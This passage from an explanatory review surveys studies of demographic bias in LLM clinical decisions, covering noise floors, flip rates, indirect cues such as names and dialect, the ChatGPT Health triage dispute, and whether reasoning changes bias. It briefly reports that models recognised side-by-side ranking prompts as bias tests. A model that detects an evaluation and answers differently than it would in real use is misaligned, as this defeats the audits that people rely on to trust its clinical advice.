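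*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor of a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps. The agent assigned an acuity level, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed pain relief and wrote the documentation. The researchers ran 16 synthetic cases ten times each, with identical text and default settings. Ten runs give 45 pairs per decision, so six yes-or-no decisions in each of 16 cases gave 4,320 pairs of answers, and 374 of those pairs (8.7%) disagreed.

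The disagreement rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so the vague question may explain some of the disagreement. Excluding that decision, the overall rate was 6.8%. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Qwen3-4B and Phi-3-mini, the two smallest models whose size is public, were at opposite extremes, so size did not predict the floor. Sixteen cases are too few for precise figures (the 95% interval for the 8.7% figure is 5.6% to 11.7%), but the models differ enough that researchers can't reuse a floor measured in another experiment.

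Switching randomness off reduced the floor to zero in three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer, and from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth. Another model, on a commercial server, still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of pairs. Such servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

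Testing without randomness can make a small shift in probability look large. If a label raises the probability of "urgent" from 49% to 51%, the share of "urgent" answers hardly changes when the software picks tokens at random, but without randomness the answer flips every time.

In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions. Sending the original prompt again flipped 5 of 24. Without that repeat run, the 6 flips would have looked like an effect of demographics. Neither count is reliable, however, because the researchers later noticed that one of their reference prompts had slightly different wording.

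### Why small effects barely raise the flip rate

Even a flip rate no higher than the noise floor does not clear a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model recommends an opioid for the first version of a case and *q* the probability for the second. The two answers differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The model disagrees with itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) on the first version and 2*q*(1 − *q*) on the second. Some algebra then gives

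expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (*q* − *p*)²

Squaring makes a small effect almost disappear. Suppose changing the patient's sex raises the probability of an opioid recommendation from 60% to 70%. The floors for the two versions are 48% and 42%, which average 45%. The square of the 0.1 difference adds only one percentage point, so the flip rate is 46%. A researcher who measured the floor on the first version alone would find fewer flips after changing the patient's sex (46%) than after changing nothing (48%), even though the change gives an opioid to ten more patients in every hundred.

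The directional difference is the full ten points. Researchers can test it with McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs whose answers agree and checks whether the rest split about evenly between the two directions, as expected if the label has no effect. The test works with a single answer per version, as long as there are many cases.

Omar and colleagues repeated 100 of the cases in their *Nature Medicine* experiment five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the overall distribution of answers can stay the same while many individual answers flip. McNemar's test can't detect effects that cancel out either, such as those for chest pain and abdominal pain in the example above. To detect these effects, researchers have to test each type of case separately or run every version many times.

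### A 20% flip rate without a noise floor

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They asked each question once without an added patient description and once with each of six descriptions, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answers with and without a description differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

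The paper reports no noise floor, although its archive contains ten runs of each question, enough to calculate one. The models ran with randomness on and without fixed seeds, the numbers that make random choices repeatable. A model that gives its usual answer 89% of the time gives different answers in about 20% of pairs of runs, so noise alone could produce the whole figure. All six openings are also compared with the same baseline answer, so one unusual baseline answer could count as six changes.

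In one case, adding the opening produced a description of a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". A model might well change its answer because the text no longer made sense. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The change rates for the six models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, but the average should be 20.3% because every model answered the same number of questions. There may be a demographic effect in these results, but we can't tell its size from the published figures.

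### Sex swaps in emergency triage

Before their study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews (2026) measured flip rates in emergency triage in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, swapping the patient's sex and first name together. They then asked five models for an acuity level, with randomness switched off. The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, 43.8% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super and close to 12% for the other three models.

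The researchers decided in advance to attribute anything below 5% to random variation, but they measured that variation in only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases (0.4%). They ran this check on a different online service from the main experiment.

The study also has a "blind" condition, which gives a rough estimate of how often each of the five models answers the same case differently. The researchers deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral. The two cases in a pair should then be identical, so any difference between the model's answers would be noise. The estimate is rough because removing the age may make some cases harder to judge, and Young and Matthews don't interpret the figures this way. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the flips more often gave the woman the less urgent level.

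| Model | Flip rate, sex and name swapped | Flip rate, details removed | Ratio, sex and name swapped | Ratio, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, swapping the patient's sex produced about as many flips as the rough floor set by the model's own inconsistency, or fewer. Nemotron's 43.8% mostly reflects that inconsistency.

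The direction of the flips is more informative. DeepSeek's flips went against women in roughly 770 pairs and against men in roughly 360, a difference of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to plausibly be chance. The imbalance disappeared when the details were removed. In chest pain, where doctors have a record of underestimating women's symptoms, 91 flips went against women and 10 against men. DeepSeek had the clearest sex bias of the models, but its flip rate was unremarkable. The model with the highest flip rate leaned slightly against men.

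The switch between online services may also explain an odd result for Gemini. Swapping only the sex changed 19.2% of its answers and swapping only the name changed 18.5%, but swapping both changed only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more consistent when the name matches the sex. However, they ran the single swaps on one service and compared them with original answers from the other, so the higher rates could include differences between the services. DeepSeek ran on the same service throughout and doesn't show this pattern (11.0% for sex, 9.9% for name and 12.0% for both).

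### Pain treatment in 24 configurations

Young and Matthews carried out a pain study in November 2026 and reported a noise floor for every model. In the first of its two experiments, four open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, read six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. The patient was a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which the case either stated or implied through a name. The models returned a pain score from 0 to 10, a class of painkiller and a one-sentence rationale.

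In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain score. The models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers, so the researchers removed it. A copied score can't differ between groups, so an audit with such cases would have found equal treatment where the model hadn't assessed the patient's pain.

The researchers compared each patient with a white man who had the same illness, and used the same seed for both runs so that they would draw the same random numbers. This removes some of the noise. It helped with most models that answered directly, but not with models that wrote a long reasoning trace first, probably because one different word early in the trace can change everything after it.

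In the first experiment, average pain scores for the other patients were within 0.12 points of the white man's, and strong-opioid rates were within 10 percentage points of his. None of these differences was significant after correction. When the researchers ran the same patient twice with different seeds, the models' opioid decisions differed in 1.7% to 17.9% of pairs. When they also changed the patient, the range was similar, at 1.4% to 19.3%.

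The second experiment tested 17 models in 24 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as reasoning on or off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 24 configurations answered the six cases, and 17 of them also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, which made 58,080 answers. On the Q-Pain cases, changing the patient's demographics altered the answer only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, by a median of half a percentage point.

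### Correcting for 1,386 comparisons

Young and Matthews compared seven groups with white men on several outcomes and in 24 configurations, for a total of 1,386 comparisons. If these were independent and the group made no difference, about 69 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A multiple-comparison correction requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The one they used limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. For a comparison to be the only significant result, its p-value must be below 0.05 divided by 1,386, or about 0.00004.

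Before correction, 25 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. None survived. (The 69 is only a rough yardstick, because all the groups share the same white male reference.)

Six results did remain significant under a milder correction, which counted only the seven comparisons for one outcome within one configuration and type of cue. In all six, a Black patient received a higher pain score or more opioids than the white man, the reverse of the human disparity. The largest opioid gap was 10 percentage points, for Black men in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on. The researchers suspect that training has made models more careful when a case states the patient's race, but they didn't test this.

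### What the experiments could have detected

A nonsignificant result means little unless the experiment could have found an effect. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that an experiment would find 80% of the time. Young and Matthews calculate it as 2.80 × *s*/√*n*. In the second experiment, *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the standard deviation of the gap across cases.

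If the gap in opioid recommendations varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × 20/√6, or about 23 points, with six cases and about 8 points with 50. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take 784 cases. The effect of race in the opioid study by Omar and colleagues was smaller than 2 points, so neither of these pain experiments could have confirmed or refuted it.

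Equivalence testing requires evidence for a claim of no difference. Researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they consider unimportant, and call two groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies within it. For pain scores, Young and Matthews set the margin at one point, half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain. All 574 differences in pain score passed. One point is a wide margin for a comparison between groups, but 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point.

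The opioid results are weaker. At a margin of 10 percentage points, 229 of the 238 Q-Pain differences in whether the model offered an opioid passed, as did 222 of the 238 in whether it chose the high dose. At 5 points, only 170 and 118 passed, respectively. In the first experiment, the confidence intervals for strong opioids reached as far as −25 and +20 points, so they rule out very little. The weak opioid evidence matters because Omar and colleagues also found nearly equal pain scores, and gaps appeared only when the models chose a treatment.

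### Reasoning, settings and unread rationales

Turning reasoning on changed the treatment of all patients much more than it changed the gaps between demographic groups. The changes differed between models. On the Q-Pain cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain almost 0.4 points higher with reasoning and offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often. On the six original cases, Qwen3.6 35B rated pain about 0.4 points lower with reasoning and recommended a strong opioid roughly 30 percentage points less often. The only gap that changed significantly was in DeepSeek's pain scores, which fell by 0.21 points for men with Black names relative to men with white names. Its scores for several other groups also fell relative to men with white names, so the change may reflect a shift in the scores for that reference group.

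The choice of model made the largest difference. For a white man with the same illnesses, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Two copies of Gemma also differed from each other. The one on a commercial server recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed one on the researchers' workstation, although their pain scores hardly differed. An audit of one installation therefore may not hold for another.

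Young and Matthews stored the one-sentence rationales but did not analyse them, so their study can't show whether the models' explanations cite race or sex. The prompt asked for the rationale after the pain score and the painkiller, so the rationale could not have influenced either. The answers are public, and the six results that favoured Black patients would be a natural place to look for omissions, because the other results established no influence that an explanation could have left out.

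### A null result with planted differences

Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first pain experiment, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, fixed their main test before collecting any data. They checked whether a reversal found in charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the charitable aid finding, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 profiles in each field and changed only the name. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests.

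The main test, on hiring, showed no reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In triage, patients with Black names received a priority rating 0.003 points higher than patients with white names on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.021. This interval is consistent with only a very small effect of names on the ratings. The triage rankings were much less precise and could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.23 positions, over three times the ranking gap in the charity study.

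Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them, which the pain study did not do. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 as 0.03 and 0.08, but with intervals that included zero. The method can therefore detect larger disparities, but not reliably ones as small as those in dispute.

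Some of their other results show that comparing otherwise identical candidates side by side can't measure bias. When four candidates differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were being careful about race in particular. Most clinical experiments present one patient at a time, and in that format the models almost never said unprompted that they were being tested.

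The researchers also found a false effect in their own data. In a follow-up with reworded instructions, job applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications. When every group had the same applications, the gap shrank to about 0.01.

### Could a real effect have gone unnoticed?

Both null results come from short cases, fixed-format answers and very few prompts. The bias might appear if the models read full medical notes and wrote freely, a possibility Young and Matthews raise themselves.

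The answer format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Omar and colleagues also made their models choose from fixed options, and still found that mental health recommendations varied greatly with the patient's housing and gender identity. Young and Matthews tested neither of those attributes and asked only about pain. The two sets of results are compatible if race and sex have little effect on pain treatment while other attributes have a large effect on other decisions.

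The choice of cases is a more serious concern. A demographic label is most likely to matter in borderline cases, and many of these were not borderline. In 9 of the 17 configurations that answered Q-Pain, the model offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time. The expert's answer to all 50 questions is to offer the low dose, so these cases can't show whether models are more likely to refuse some patients an opioid when refusal is correct. Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six original cases one fixed pain score, whoever the patient was.

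Relying on one prompt is also risky. Two rewordings made no difference to the hiring ratings in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, but in the triage experiment, an instruction to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3%. The flips remained evenly balanced between women and men.

Despite all this, the evidence against a large race or sex gap in these models is strong for pain scores but not for opioids. In the human studies, women were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely than men to receive pain relief. Fifty cases could have been too few to detect a gap of that size in a model, and a model with a gap at the lower end could even have passed the 10-point equivalence test.

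## Names and other indirect cues, real patient records and a product in use

Most of the experiments described so far stated the patient's race, sex or housing. Clinicians seldom do this. Young and Matthews point out that few notes open with "a 38-year-old Black woman". In practice, a model is more likely to receive a name, a message in the patient's own style, a record of how the patient arrived, or a colleague's remark that the patient "insists" on being in pain.

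### Why a model may respond differently to a name

Developers tune a model by showing it good answers and rewarding the answers that raters prefer. When these examples concern discrimination, they probably name the group, because those cases are the easiest to recognise. The model could then learn to answer carefully when a prompt contains the word "Black", but still respond to a name or a dialect using associations from its original training text. If so, an audit that states the patient's race tests only the cue that developers have trained the model to handle.

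*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that earlier studies found less bias when a prompt stated a person's group than when a name or writing sample implied it. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found the opposite when it tested which names models associate with Straattaal, a variety of Dutch spoken across several ethnic groups. All the models linked it with the names of people with a migration background. Naming the language varieties and ethnic categories strengthened the link by 0.36 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the larger models came close to that maximum. This is weak evidence about medical decisions, since a model that knows who speaks Straattaal can match the names without treating anybody worse. In pain treatment, Young and Matthews found no disadvantage for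 Black or Hispanic patients that appeared with names but not with labels.

### Four cues for the same race

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of cue changes an audit's conclusion. They collected requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or sex, and sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In a typical medical request, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor, and the model may answer only yes or no. The researchers signalled race in four ways:

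- a line stating that the user is, for example, a Black man
- a line giving the user's first name, taken from one of three lists
- the same request rewritten in African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans
- an earlier conversation between a model and a real person from the group

Each combination of a model and a type of advice is a separate audit, for a total of nine. In eight of them, at least one cue showed a higher rate or salary for Black users and at least one other showed a lower one, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Those eight must include at least two of the three medical audits. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap in 32.4% of cases, and about the direction of the gender gap in 22.6%. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine audits of race,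 while names rarely did.

Most of the cues are not necessarily accurate, and many of the gaps were small. Each estimate drew on thousands of prompts, so even a slight gap can be statistically significant. Still, the form of the cue mattered more than the group it indicated. A given cue produced nearly the same changes for Black and white users (a correlation of about 0.98), while different cues for the same group produced much less similar changes (about 0.66).

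One reason is that models often don't connect an indirect cue with race. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often the models guessed "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, by list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
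| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 never predicted "Black" from the dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. The likely cause is the change in the request's grammar and vocabulary. Across all nine audits, the prompt's reading level predicted the answer. In the medical audits, a difference of one school grade in reading level was associated with a change of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points in the chance of a "yes".

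A model's guess about race is only indirect evidence of what it computes when it gives advice. But if dialect can change the advice without any inference about race, searching the explanations for mentions of race would miss dialect's influence. A faithful explanation would have to cite the way the user writes.

### How patients and clinicians phrase things

Patients' messages also differ in tone and layout. In *The Medium Is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered messages in nine ways that left the medical facts alone (such as adding typing errors, extra white space or colourful language) and asked four models what the patient should do. After the alterations, the models recommended managing the problem at home 7 to 9% more often, and their advice became less accurate. It was also less accurate for women than for men, even after the researchers removed every marker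 of gender. The models may have responded to a style they associate with women. Women may also have written about problems that are harder to judge.

Clinicians' wording can have a stronger effect. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote one neutral case for each of four stigmatised conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain. They replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting" on it in the reworded one. Nine models read 128 versions of each note, with different patient names, ages, sexes and races, and chose one of four treatment options.

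All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence shifted their choices significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt affected treatment most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no objective test. Demographic labels likewise seem to matter most when the symptoms leave room for interpretation. The stigmatising wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, sex or race.

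That comparison is somewhat uneven, because the demographic versions changed only a few details while the most heavily altered notes changed 21. Some replacements also changed the facts. A patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and a careful doctor might respond to that difference. The significance tests count 128 versions of one case as separate observations, although a model that ignores demographics will answer nearly all of them alike. The consistent direction of the results across nine models is therefore better evidence than the p-values.

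Race could affect a model's recommendations through such wording, as sex could through the word "anxious" in rheumatology referrals. Huang and colleagues cite a study of health records that found racial bias in how clinicians assess patients' credibility.

### Thirty-two details in emergency records

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested details that can stand in for social circumstances, such as insurance, living situation, missed appointments and means of arrival. The cases came from 220 visits in MIMIC, a public collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each visit, GPT-4o-mini received the patient's complaint, vital signs, age, sex and race. It assigned an acuity level to this basic version, to one with a favourable sentence about the social detail added, and to one with an unfavourable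 sentence added.

For three quarters of the 32 details, the average acuity level differed significantly between the favourable and unfavourable sentences. Chance would produce only one or two such results. Other details moved the level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. But Aljohani and colleagues saw similar shifts after adding almost any line, so adding a sentence may be enough to change the level, whatever its content.

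Many of the sentences also contain information that a triage nurse would want. The uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and a delay can make an illness more dangerous. Another patient left hospital within the past two weeks, and a third is afraid of a violent partner. Zhang removed some clinical hints from the sentences but left these in, so the three-quarters figure overstates how often the model responded to irrelevant information.

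Arrival by ambulance seems neutral, but it could produce a racial gap in urgency ratings. In the records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same acuity level. GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, so it could rate white patients as more urgent without responding to race. Zhang inferred this gap from the two findings and did not measure it directly. The model may also be right to consider the ambulance if patients who arrive in one are sicker.

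### Using outcomes as a standard

The patient's later outcome can show which answer was better, which a label swap cannot. Suppose a model places a man third in the queue, but ninth when his record mentions that he is homeless. Moving him down was dangerous if he needed intensive care that night, but ninth may have been the better place if he went home with a sprained ankle. A physician's judgment can also serve as a standard, as it did for Omar and colleagues, but physicians may share the bias being tested.

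Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) applied an outcome standard to emergency triage in a study for *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Young and Matthews, they found harmful changes in priority when a record mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits or the patient's age, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. Most of the details that led to harmful changes carry stigma, which fits the results of Huang and colleagues.

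Answers can change without any of the changes being harmful. In the experiment by Aljohani and colleagues, insurance and the need for an interpreter often changed the acuity level. This finding and the absence of harmful changes can both be true if the changes in acuity rarely lower a seriously ill patient's priority, or if the models differ.

Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of urgency, because care affects them. If staff treat a patient quickly, he may never need intensive care, and his record will make him look less urgent than he was on arrival. Hospital admission also depends on doctors' decisions, so if they admit one group less readily, a model that underestimates that group's urgency will appear to be correct.

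### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team led from Mount Sinai, began testing it through its ordinary web page. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with and without measurements such as laboratory results. They presented each of the resulting 60 cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions combined the patient's race (Black or white) and sex with an obstacle to getting care and an "anchoring" remark that offered false reassurance or alarm. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

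The tool chose too low a level of care in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%) to cases that required the emergency department, and this result drew the most attention. The cases came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a later check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool chose the emergency department all 128 times.

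The table shows how each detail changed the answers. The middle column covers cases with one correct answer in which the patient needed to see a doctor within 48 hours. The right-hand column covers borderline cases, in which physicians accepted either of two levels.

| Detail changed | Level too low, clear cases | Shift from the baseline answer, borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white | 14.3% → 17.0% | 9.6% → 7.1% |
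| Woman instead of man | 14.3% → 17.0% | 7.5% → 9.2% |
| Obstacle to care added | 17.0% → 14.3% | 7.1% → 9.6% |
| Anchoring remark added | 17.9% → 13.4% | 3.3% → 13.3% |

Only the effect of anchoring in borderline cases was statistically significant. The odds ratio for race in the clear cases was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of undertriage for Black patients could be anywhere from about half as high to more than seven times as high.

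The interval is this wide because few cases could have revealed a difference. The tool undertriaged the patient in only 35 of the 224 answers in this comparison, and 28 of those were among the 32 versions of the asthma scenario. Nine of the 14 cases produced no undertriage. The team collected only one answer per version, so it is unknown how much the tool's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. The prompt stated race only for Black patients, so the comparison is between "Black" and no stated race.

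In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the result does not rule out meaningful undertriage of Black patients. In the same reply, they quoted a revised passage that describes the tool as resistant to sociodemographic bias, a stronger claim than the interval supports.

The tool's explanations of the asthma case were similar across patients. They repeatedly cited the ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. One explanation identified raised carbon dioxide in the blood as an early warning and then discounted it. A doctor reading a single answer could catch this error but could not detect an effect of race.

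### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading about how the product performs in real situations. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The company also said that the product was still available to only a limited number of users and that it was working on safety before a wider release. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, expected the tool to do no better with the incomplete accounts that real patients give, because the study's cases were complete and well organised.

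Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this dispute on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. They first used their own asthma case. Three models chose the emergency department in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they answered freely, which supports OpenAI's objection. The researchers then gave six models the 60 original cases, with results less favourable to OpenAI. On the four emergency cases, the models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% when patients wrote naturally and the models answered freely.

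Part of that increase comes from scoring, because every free answer counted as undertriage had recommended same-day care, just short of the emergency category. Many answers also depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report next, which a single-message test cannot follow up. So the format can change the measured error rate considerably, in either direction. The repeat of the 60 cases used only the reference patient, a white man, so it did not test the effect of race.

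Talking with a chatbot does not guarantee better decisions either. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* describes an Oxford experiment in which people discussed assigned medical scenarios with chatbots. Only 43% chose the right next step afterward. Two users described the same dangerous headache slightly differently, and the chatbot told one to go to the emergency room and the other to take aspirin at home. OpenAI replied that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT.

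### What nobody has observed in practice

None of these studies followed real patients who acted on a model's advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal that they had no data on actual use. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists children's care, medication safety and languages other than English among the subjects of further tests. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test of such tools will be how they perform in real triage.

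To measure demographic differences in the advice a chatbot gives once it is in use, researchers would need whole conversations, including the follow-up questions, from patients whose race, sex, income and insurance they know from another source. They would also need to learn whether the patient or clinician followed the advice and what happened afterwards. A company that runs a chatbot has the conversations but seldom the outcomes. Those are in hospital records, which don't include what the patient typed at home. The measurements would also have to continue over time, because the company can change the model from one month to the next.

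## Whether asking for step-by-step reasoning changes the bias

An auditor who wants to read a model's reasons usually has to ask for them, which changes the prompt. Reasons that the model writes before its answer can also affect that answer. The auditor may then be studying a different decision from the one a hospital gets when it asks only for an acuity level.

### Why reasoning could reduce bias or increase it

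Step-by-step reasoning could reduce bias by basing the answer more on clinical facts. Once a model has written several sentences about a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure, the word "Black" or "woman" is a smaller part of the text it answers from. Outside medicine, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning greatly reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models but barely changed it in Gemini and Llama models.

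Reasoning could also increase bias, because the model builds each step on the ones before it. If it mentions drug-seeking early in a pain case, it may treat that as established in later steps. In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025), when DeepSeek's reasoning models answered questions about age incorrectly, they often restated the context neutrally at first and then moved towards a stereotype. The wrong answers also had longer reasoning, but this could be because those questions were harder.

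Reasoning can both reduce and increase bias in the same model. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-weight models with reasoning on and off as they predicted income, reoffending and credit default for 41,404 pairs of records that differed only in race or sex. Reasoning removed 620 of the flips, or cases where the prediction differed within a pair, that occurred without it, and created 3,508 new ones. Yet the average gap between groups rose in four of the nine combinations of model and task, fell in four and hardly changed in one. Auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending on whether they count flips or compare averages.

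Pan and colleagues turned off random sampling, so random token choices can't explain the new flips. But only a control that changes an irrelevant word could show whether changing a patient's race or sex alters a long reasoning trace more than any other small edit does.

### Early results on heart disease and pain

*ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management* (Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first clinical tests. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 three short cases of a 65-year-old with chest pain. Two were heart attacks and the third was unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but tests show no damage. They varied the patient's race or sex and asked about each treatment 200 times per case. They then repeated the experiment, asking the model to explain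 its reasoning before it answered.

The table shows the gaps in how often the model recommended each treatment, in percentage points, first without and then with an explanation.

| Treatment | Men minus women | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Angiography (imaging of the heart's arteries) or stress test | 10.8 → −0.3 | 13.7 → 5.7 |
| High-dose statin | 24.0 → 7.0 | 7.0 → 9.8 |
| Beta blocker | 6.3 → 2.8 | 9.5 → 11.0 |
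| Nitroglycerin | 8.7 → 7.8 | 5.8 → 1.0 |

Six of these eight gaps shrank and two grew. The racial gap in statins widened for Black patients by Zhang and colleagues' own counts, although they describe it as narrower. It narrowed for Hispanic patients, from 20.2 to 12.5 points.

A smaller gap didn't always mean better care. The gap between men and women in recommendations for angiography and stress tests closed because the rate for men fell from 99.2% to 88.8%, while the rate for women stayed near 89%. The researchers attribute the fall to answers that recommended consulting a specialist instead. For patients with no stated race or sex, having the model explain its reasoning raised the rate of recommending high-dose statins from 67% to 78% but lowered the rate for beta blockers from 98% to 77%.

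The angiography gaps also came from a single case. The model always recommended a test for the two heart attacks, with or without an explanation. For unstable angina, it recommended one in 86.5% of answers for white patients and 37.5% for Black patients without an explanation, and in 78% and 61% with one. Running one case 200 times measures the gap precisely for that text, but not for other patients with unstable angina.

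Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on the Q-Pain cases with three kinds of prompt. One prompt contained only the case and the question, another added a solved example, and a third added an explanation to the example and asked the model to explain its own answer. They measured how much the probability of refusing pain medicine differed between demographic groups, relative to the variation within each group. The prompt that asked for an explanation produced the smallest differences on average, although GPT-4's differences grew for chronic cancer pain.

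In the sample prompt that Poulain and colleagues published, however, the answer "Yes" comes before the explanation. A model that followed this format would have answered before explaining, so its own reasoning could not have reduced the bias. The instruction to explain, or the explanation in the example, may have reduced it instead. Refusals also became rarer with this prompt, falling below 0.2% for Google's Gemma, and when refusals are that rare, their rates can differ only slightly between groups.

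This result is less relevant to current models, because Young and Matthews later found only very small gaps in pain scores on the same cases, whether reasoning was on or off.

### Race and sex in emergency triage

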